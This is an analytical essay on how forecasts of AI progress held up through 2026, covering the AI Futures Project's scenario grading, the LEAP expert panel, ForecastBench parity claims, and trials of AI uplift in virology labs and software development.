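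Progress then picked up, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. The group raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

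Part of the rise since February comes from changes in what the group counts. It dropped the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and it began to grade the coding speed-up separately for publicly available and internal AI systems. The benchmark predictions had been among the slowest, so dropping them probably raised the average. The biggest error in the August grading was on public concern about AI, which has not grown at all in the survey the group uses. One reader argued that this measure should not count because public attention does not change how fast AI advances, and one author agreed that leaving it out might have been better.

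Kokotajlo calculated that the leading AI company will fully automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it continues at 60%.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, the coding speed-up and public opinion. It closed on 25 January. Traders on Manifold have since bet on copies of several of its questions. They are different people from the survey's respondents and had some extra months of information.

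One of these questions concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single number. In January 2026, when the best score was 154 and rising by about 15.5 points a year, Cotra forecast a high of 169 for the year. In April the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. The best score had reached 161 by August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and in September Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167. If the best score keeps rising at about 15 points a year, it will end 2026 at around 172, between the two forecasts.

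Forecasts of METR's time horizon have not held up as well. Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was just under five hours. Her forecast was slightly above the long-run trend, which implied a little less than 20 hours. By early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low, and she explained why in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The outcome may be hard to establish, though. In May METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

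This could also be a problem for a survey question about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles. In March, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of about 3.9 months, but traders gave at least a 15% chance to each of four ranges: under 3 months, 3 to 3.5, 3.5 to 4, and 4 to 4.5.

Cotra's revenue forecast also looks too low again, although she had learned from the year before. She expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $110 billion in December 2026, nearly four times the 2025 figure. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and in late September Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's near $70 billion. If both reports are right, those two companies alone passed her forecast about three months early. Her 80th percentile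 was $300 billion, so the result is still well inside the range she considered likely.

Forecasts of public opinion about AI depended on which poll the forecaster had in mind. Cotra expected optimists to outnumber pessimists by four percentage points, based on a poll by the analyst David Shor that had found a similar gap. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* were betting on a YouGov poll, and their median forecast was about −14 points.

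Cotra also listed five pairs of tasks in January. She gave AI systems about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she checked all ten for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Subject | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
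| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper worthy of a top journal | Arguably done |

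Cotra estimated that AI systems were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That estimate is rough, partly because she relied heavily on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, to research and judge the tasks, though she sometimes overruled them. The harder mathematics task may not count as done if AI systems must write the paper as well as prove the result, because several readers doubted that the systems could explain their research well enough. She had also chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI than most real work.

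## How have the forecasts of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel held up since 2025?

For the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute invited the kinds of specialists policymakers would probably consult, and asked them new questions about once a month. Respondents to AI Digest's surveys, by contrast, volunteered, and most of them expected AI to advance fast. LEAP ran eight rounds of questions, called waves, between June 2025 and May 2026. Many of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, but AI systems have already passed several of the panel's forecasts, including one for 2030.

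### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by the end of the panel's first three waves, including 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute found them through lists of highly cited authors, top-rated conference papers, people credited with building leading models, and staff of think tanks. For comparison, it also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had taken part in its earlier studies.

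Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, which it calculates with proper scoring rules. On each of the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

Few of the people on the institute's lists took part. Of the 1,640 people on the industry list, 57 had completed a survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents, while staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. The institute gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups, which hardly changes the forecasts. But it can only adjust for traits that it recorded. An economist who agrees to answer questions about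 AI every month may see its future differently from one who declines, and weighting by age or employer would not correct for that.

The number of experts completing a survey also fell at first, by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

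In those early waves, experts expected more progress than the public on most questions, and superforecasters expected slightly less than experts. The four kinds of expert rarely differed. Murphy and colleagues checked whether careless or uninformed answers might explain why the public expected less. They took 832 members of the public who had earlier made forecasts on 24 short-range questions, on topics such as temperatures and share prices, and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress in 28% of cases and more in 22%, and in the rest the two halves were statistically indistinguishable. Skill at short-range forecasting was not associated with expecting faster or slower AI progress.

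For most numerical questions, each panellist gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The institute's "median expert" forecast is the median of the experts' 50th percentiles, and forecasts vary widely around it. On average, about half of the variation comes from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. For example, the median expert expected Americans to use generative AI for 18% of their work hours in 2030, but a quarter of experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. An outcome far from the published median may therefore still have seemed likely to many panellists.

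### Questions that the panel settles itself

Data from outside the panel will settle most LEAP questions, such as those about the best score on a benchmark or the share of electricity that AI uses. For others, the Forecasting Research Institute will poll the panel again and use its answer. In the eighth wave, which the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as an AI system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Their median dates, if it happens, were 2050 for experts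 and 2047 for superforecasters.

This method, which researchers call intersubjective resolution, lets the institute award prizes on questions that no dataset can answer. The score then measures how well someone predicted the panel's opinion, which is not quite the same as predicting what happens with AI. This difference caused problems for the institute in November 2025.

The question was about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario, and a 28% chance for the "slow" one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, an Effective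 Altruism Forum user, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal explained it more fully in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A variation on titotal's example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The share she should expect, on average, is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. This is her best answer if the institute scores by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely, which also differs from the 23% chance she gives to rapid progress.

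It is also unclear how people interpreted the question. The scenario descriptions made it three and a half pages long, and nothing at the end restated what it asked. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread it. The institute had already dropped another question, about AI use in schools, from its analysis because so many people misunderstood it.

The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, the corresponding author, argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. He and his colleague Connacher Murphy also defended asking about the panel's later opinion, arguing that a direct question about whether progress will be "rapid" could not be scored in 2030. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood,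 but suggested asking both a direct question and a scoreable one.

A commenter on titotal's post raised a separate problem that the correction does not address. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while the Metaculus community expected reliable household robots only in mid-2032. Anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no lower option. So the 23% figure is poor evidence of what experts believe about the speed of AI progress, and it would be a mistake to compare it with outcomes as though it were a probability.

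### Forecasts that have come due or been overtaken

The institute does not appear to have published a formal accuracy report on LEAP comparable to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, though it has commented on individual results as they came in. The broadest comparison so far is an informal one by a panellist. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself against 18 months of progress.

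The table gives the panel's median forecasts on the questions that events have settled or overtaken. The figures for work and revenue and the latest FrontierMath score come from Todd.

| Question | When the panel answered | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 40.7% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
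| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | November to December 2025 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2030 | November to December 2025 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April to May 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 2025 | About 4% for most panellists | 5.7% |
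| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Not stated | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | August to September 2025 | Experts 10% | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026 |

The best score on **FrontierMath** was 19% when the panel answered. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. In about half a year, the score had risen by nearly two-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by 2030.

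Later scores are not directly comparable because Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A correct solution gets no credit if the stored answer is wrong, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. A score of 75% might have been impossible on the original problems. But the 2025 scores, which came before the correction, already suggested that the forecast was too slow.

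Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and says this was more than most panellists expected. Murphy and colleagues show the question for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have the first year wrong. Either way, the record had passed 32% by the end of 2025. AI Digest's volunteers had forecast close to that year-end score about half a year before LEAP asked its more eminent panel.

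**LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard)** consists of difficult programming problems that its makers replace regularly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, soon after the survey closed. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

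However, the test had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment under the institute's post. When the panel answered, the best four models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% could plausibly have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%.

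Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, but does not say which problems it refers to. Eight problems out of 15 would be 53%, so it may come from a different quarterly set of the same size. The institute's 33% is better documented. The difference matters little for judging the forecast, since both figures are more than twice the forecast and the question counts the best score on any set. Taking the best of many scores on small, changing tests raises the result, so forecasters had reason to predict a score above the latest one. Todd's own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, which he describes as well above average among experts, superforecasters and the public.

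**METR's time horizon.** The panel's question used an 80% success rate, stricter than the 50% METR usually emphasizes. The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The survey closed three days later, so most panellists probably answered without knowing about that result.

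The May figure had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year. It was within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left. (Todd says that a model reached three hours in April, perhaps using the model's release date rather than the date METR published its result.) To rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is roughly its average pace since 2019. At that pace from the May figure, it would still reach between six and seven hours by the end of the year, compared with Todd's forecast of six.

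In the same wave, panellists predicted when a model would first manage tasks of eight hours or more at 80% success. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. If the time horizon doubles about every four months, as recent estimates suggest, it will pass eight hours around the end of 2026, though METR's current tasks may be too short to confirm it.

Todd writes that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025 and that the true figure was 5.7%. He counts this as another forecast that was too low. The panel's starting point complicates that verdict, because the institute had told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint of that range, 4.1%.

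A forecast of 4% therefore implied that use would double. If the midpoint is right, use grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%, so the panel expected too much growth and its forecast was too low only because it started from a figure that was half the true one. AI Digest's outdated revenue figure similarly misled its respondents. The revised range for 2024 already includes 5.7%, so the result is weak evidence in either direction.

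According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. He does not say when the superforecasters made this forecast, so it is hard to tell how large the error was given the time they had. Even the *AI 2027* scenario was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast may prove too high. His median for leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, though he expects the result to fall within his range.

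**A Millennium Prize Problem.** In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous unsolved problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In the second wave, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% for 2027.

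In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not formally validated it, and this could take years. Many of the panellists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. The answer for 2027 may therefore depend on whether the question requires the award or only a convincing proof. If the question resolves as yes, the 10% forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.81. One such event would not show that the experts were miscalibrated, and a quarter of them had given 20% or more.

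Nearly all of these misses are forecasts that were too slow, but the selection effect Dillon found in Metaculus' date questions applies here too. A forecast that is too slow can be proved wrong years before its date, while one that is too fast can't be proved wrong until its date arrives, so the misses so far lean more towards slow forecasts than the panel's whole record will. The end-of-2025 questions avoid this effect because they came due regardless of what happened. On those, the panel's forecasts were too low on FrontierMath, if Todd's account of them is right, and too low on work for a reason that had little to do with AI. Todd also notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

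### When would AI forecast as well as superforecasters?

The panel has also forecast when an AI system will beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. This Forecasting Research Institute benchmark compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024. In the fifth wave, which the institute published in February 2026, the median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

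About five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and these suit systems that can look up a lot of data. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events that call for judgment. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these.

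The claim of parity rests on statistical tests that failed to find a difference. If Cassi AI's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters over both kinds of question, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to it about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14% and 16%. These tests don't establish parity, because a figure of 14% would also be unsurprising if those systems were slightly worse. The institute said that the evidence fitted parity better than superiority. The panel's question remains open because it asked when AI would beat the superforecasters, but even the earliest of the three median forecasts now looks too late.

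Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruits its superforecasters, had objected to the way the institute presented the February forecasts. In a blog post the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the full report contained a passage that the post left out. Many of the superforecasters who gave early dates had also argued that beating the benchmark would mean little. They expected an early win because of how the benchmark works:

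- The superforecasters answered once, in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty to the comparison.
- Many questions concern weather, sports and finance, where a computer's access to data counts for more than judgment.
- The institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so sooner or later one will pass the mark by luck.

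Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that AI developers now know where the dataset questions come from and can train for them. The superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and individually, although research on superforecasting finds that they do best in teams.

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points hold up. The institute concedes that its comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. One piece of Good Judgment's evidence is out of date, however. It wrote in early 2026 that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions, but by July Cassi AI's system ranked above them on those questions.

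An AI system could score well on market questions by staying close to the crowd's forecast, which is useful but is not the same as forecasting well alone. *The copier line* compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of market prices, using 423,396 resolved market forecasts from ForecastBench. One model's forecasts tracked the prices it had been shown almost perfectly, with a figure of 0.994. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Two, including one from Cassi AI, did better on a simple test, but neither result held after correcting for the number of entries tested.

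In comparisons with other strong forecasters, humans were still ahead. Metaculus's best human forecasters beat bots by a large margin on the same live questions in each of four quarterly tournaments, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. They still led individual bots in May 2026. The July essay that prompted the institute's announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, put the best humans slightly ahead and predicted parity in about six months. All of these estimates fall before the end of 2028, the superforecasters' median year, and well before the experts' and the public's median years. It is therefore clearer that the panel's forecasts were too late than by how much.

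### Todd's comparison of the groups

Todd, a member of the panel, concluded in an October 2026 post that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. His scoring is informal and uses no rule that would let readers compare the groups. He is also grading his own forecasts, though he says that two of his five formal forecasts on the panel, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow. He says the other three are consistent with his ranges.

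There is good evidence that the public's forecasts have been less accurate than the experts'. The public's medians were lower or later than the experts' on FrontierMath, both of METR's questions and ForecastBench, and progress on most of these has been faster than the experts expected. But experts have not always forecast well. Todd cites a December 2024 survey, separate from LEAP, in which the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this importance until about 2054.

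Superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts on every AI benchmark in the XPT, and slightly slower progress overall in LEAP's first waves. By the spring of 2026, they gave almost the same forecast as experts for METR's time horizon at the end of the year, and earlier dates than experts for the eight-hour milestone, for AI beating superforecasters and for general intelligence.

The panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, superforecasters changed their average rating the most, from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. A ranking of these groups based mostly on forecasts from 2025 may not reflect how they forecast now.

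The conclusion about company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison because leaders did not answer the panel's questions. They made public statements, usually without probabilities, definitions or rules for settling them, so anyone comparing the statements with events has to choose which ones count and decide when each has come true. Murphy and colleagues collected several. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen on any ordinary reading. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which runs until January 2029. Of these three predictions,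 only Musk's has passed its deadline.

Choosing statements after the outcome is known makes this worse. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics. Some of the many public claims about AI will turn out to be right, and people remember those.

Todd also estimates, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. On the measure that the AI Futures Project used for its scenario, that is between a third of the predicted pace and the full pace. Calling the leaders only a little too optimistic plays down how large an error it is when something forecast for six months away takes 18. The panel's error on FrontierMath was larger in years, since a score that the median expert expected at the end of 2030 arrived by September 2026. But a five-year forecast leaves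 more room for error than a six-month one, and no one has asked both groups the same question with the same deadline.

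## Does the direction of the error depend on what is being forecast?

Several of the LEAP panel's forecasts have already proved too slow. But Prieto found that forecasts of computing power and research output were too fast, and respondents to the 2025 survey expected far more public concern about technology than pollsters found. A common explanation is that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how fast it affects anything else. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, has written that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, and more useful at the rate predicted by people who expect it late. Epoch AI's analyst thought the 2025 survey largely supported Patel, except possibly on revenue.

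### The results by subject

The table sorts the scored forecasts by subject. Each year is when the outcome became known. "Overtaken" marks a forecast that actual progress passed before the forecast's date.

| Subject | Forecasts made by 2022 | Forecasts made since late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hypermind 2022: too slow; Hypermind 2023: about right; XPT 2024: too slow | AI Digest survey 2025: about right; LEAP 2026: too slow (overtaken) |
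| Language and knowledge tests | Hypermind 2022 and 2023: too slow; XPT 2024: too slow | None |
| Coding | None | AI Digest survey 2025: too fast on SWE-bench Verified, about right on RE-Bench; *AI 2027* scenario 2025: too fast; LEAP 2025: too slow (overtaken) |
| Cybersecurity | None | AI Digest survey 2025: too slow |
| Computer use | None | AI Digest survey 2025: too slow |
| Computing power | Metaculus 2021–23: too fast | *AI 2027* scenario 2025: about right |
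| Publications | Metaculus 2021–23: too fast | None |
| Revenue | None | AI Digest survey 2025: too slow; *AI 2027* scenario 2025: about right; LEAP 2026: too slow (overtaken) |
| Adoption | None | LEAP 2025: too slow, but from a wrong starting figure |
| Public concern | None | AI Digest survey 2025: too fast; *AI 2027* scenario 2026: too fast |

Prieto's benchmark category, on which forecasts were too slow, has no row of its own because it pools tests of language, images and games.

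The first half of the common summary holds for four of the five kinds of test. The exception is coding, where forecasts have erred in both directions, even within a single year. The 2025 survey and *AI 2027* both predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred, though the two groups of forecasters overlap and flawed problems probably held the scores down. The survey's overestimate could easily have been larger. Epoch AI noticed that some people with low forecasts had reasoned from the best score before o3, probably because AI Digest did not update its background figures until several weeks after the survey opened. The LEAP panel, by contrast, underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro.

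Financial forecasts have erred in both directions. The 2025 survey's median revenue forecast was about half the actual figure, but *AI 2027* predicted faster growth in OpenAI's valuation than occurred, and Prieto's forecasters were slightly too fast on economic indicators. A company's valuation depends on what investors expect over many years, while annualized revenue depends on what customers paid in one month, so a forecast can be accurate for one and wrong for the other.

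Forecasts of computing power fit neither half of this pattern. Prieto's forecasters were too fast, while *AI 2027* was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it could not rule this out because companies disclose so little. Participants in the XPT expected spending on training to grow far more slowly than Epoch AI estimates it has. The three groups were forecasting different quantities, so their errors don't show a single direction for computing power as a whole.

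None of the rows measures whether AI helps people do their work. People have forecast the results of two randomized trials that did measure this, one with novices in a biology laboratory and one with professional programmers.

### A virology test and a laboratory

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and how that would change if language models reached certain abilities. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

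The test consists of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 survived review, most of them with an image. Virologists answered questions that matched their declared specialities. They averaged 22.1% with internet access, eWeek reported, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

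The survey asked when an AI system would match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than matching the average virologist. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists do, and found that o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the participants answered. Most of the forecasts were therefore more than five years too late.

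Some of that error was about what models could already do. According to SecureBio, AI models began to outscore human virologists in February 2024, more than a year before the o3 result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice biology benchmarks in early 2023, then approached perfect scores on most of them. Anyone extrapolating from those benchmarks would have expected models to outscore virologists early too.

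The selection effect that Dillon identified also applies to this result. The institute asked about thirteen scenarios and reports that AI systems have met one threshold and probably a second, on long written answers about making biological threats. Most participants expected these abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and nobody can yet tell whether their dates for the other scenarios were too late or too early.

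Participants in this study underestimated a model's score on written questions. Epoch AI's analyst read too much into this result by citing it as a sign that biology experts had drastically underestimated "uplift", meaning how much AI improves what a person can do. A later trial measured uplift directly, and the forecasters overestimated it.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 novices the necessary materials, very little instruction and eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus by inserting DNA into cells. The novices were randomly assigned either to a group that could use the internet or to one that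 could also use several language models, some with biosecurity safeguards removed.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete all three tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
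| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The predictions of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

The results fit four successes among 77 people with language models and five among 76 without, while the median forecast for the first group was equivalent to about 21 successes. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. But chance is unlikely to explain the forecasters' error, because a 5.2% success rate in a group that size would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 13%.

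The virologists had the highest forecasts but expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. They thought language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' main error was overestimating what novices can do with the internet alone. Predicting how much AI will help requires judging how hard the task is for beginners, and the virologists judged this least accurately despite knowing the task best. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, though the ordering held in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples.

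This survey also asked about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, which could qualify through economic damage as well as deaths. The median was again 0.3%. If these forecasters had agreed with the earlier experts that matching top virologists would raise the risk fivefold, o3's score should have raised their estimate. They were mostly different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters expect a test score to change their risk estimates more than it does once the result is known. After the trial's results came out, the median among those who answered a second time fell to 0.2%.

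They also became much more cautious about future trials. They now expect a success rate of 7% with language models if someone repeats the experiment in 2026, and 11% if someone repeats it in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. After overestimating progress by 2025, they may now be underestimating the 2026 result, since the models will be a year better.

### Forecasts of a trial with software developers

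In METR's trial, people predicting the effects of AI on their own profession made a similar error. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large, mature software projects in the study. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, using AI to split the work into smaller pieces or produce longer code could not make them look more productive.

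When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a value of −0.24 means that tasks took 24% less time. The researchers estimated it with a regression that adjusts for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

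The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. The researchers also gave a detailed description of the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who forecast cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), so every group's average forecast was well outside the interval. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

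The experts had some financial incentive to forecast carefully. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third up to $100, with the payment falling by the square of their error. The penalty was mild, since an expert who gave the average forecast would still have earned about $20 of a possible $50. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring rule was improper in the statistical sense, because the payment could not go below zero, so errors beyond a certain size did not reduce it further.

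The developers' forecasts were nonetheless informative. Predicted and actual task times had a correlation of about 0.6 in both conditions. AI did not slow the developers down on the tasks where they had expected the biggest savings, and it slowed them down most where they had expected the smallest. They could rank the tasks by how useful AI would be but were wrong about the direction of its average effect, as would happen if they consistently overestimated the savings.

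Sixteen developers working on code they knew well are a narrow sample. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that this familiarity and the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown, and warn that AI could speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The experts knew about the setting when they made their forecasts, so the setting does not excuse their error, but it limits what the error shows about how well they would forecast AI's usefulness elsewhere.

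METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is distinguishable from no effect.

METR considers these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and struggled to report how long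 each task had taken.

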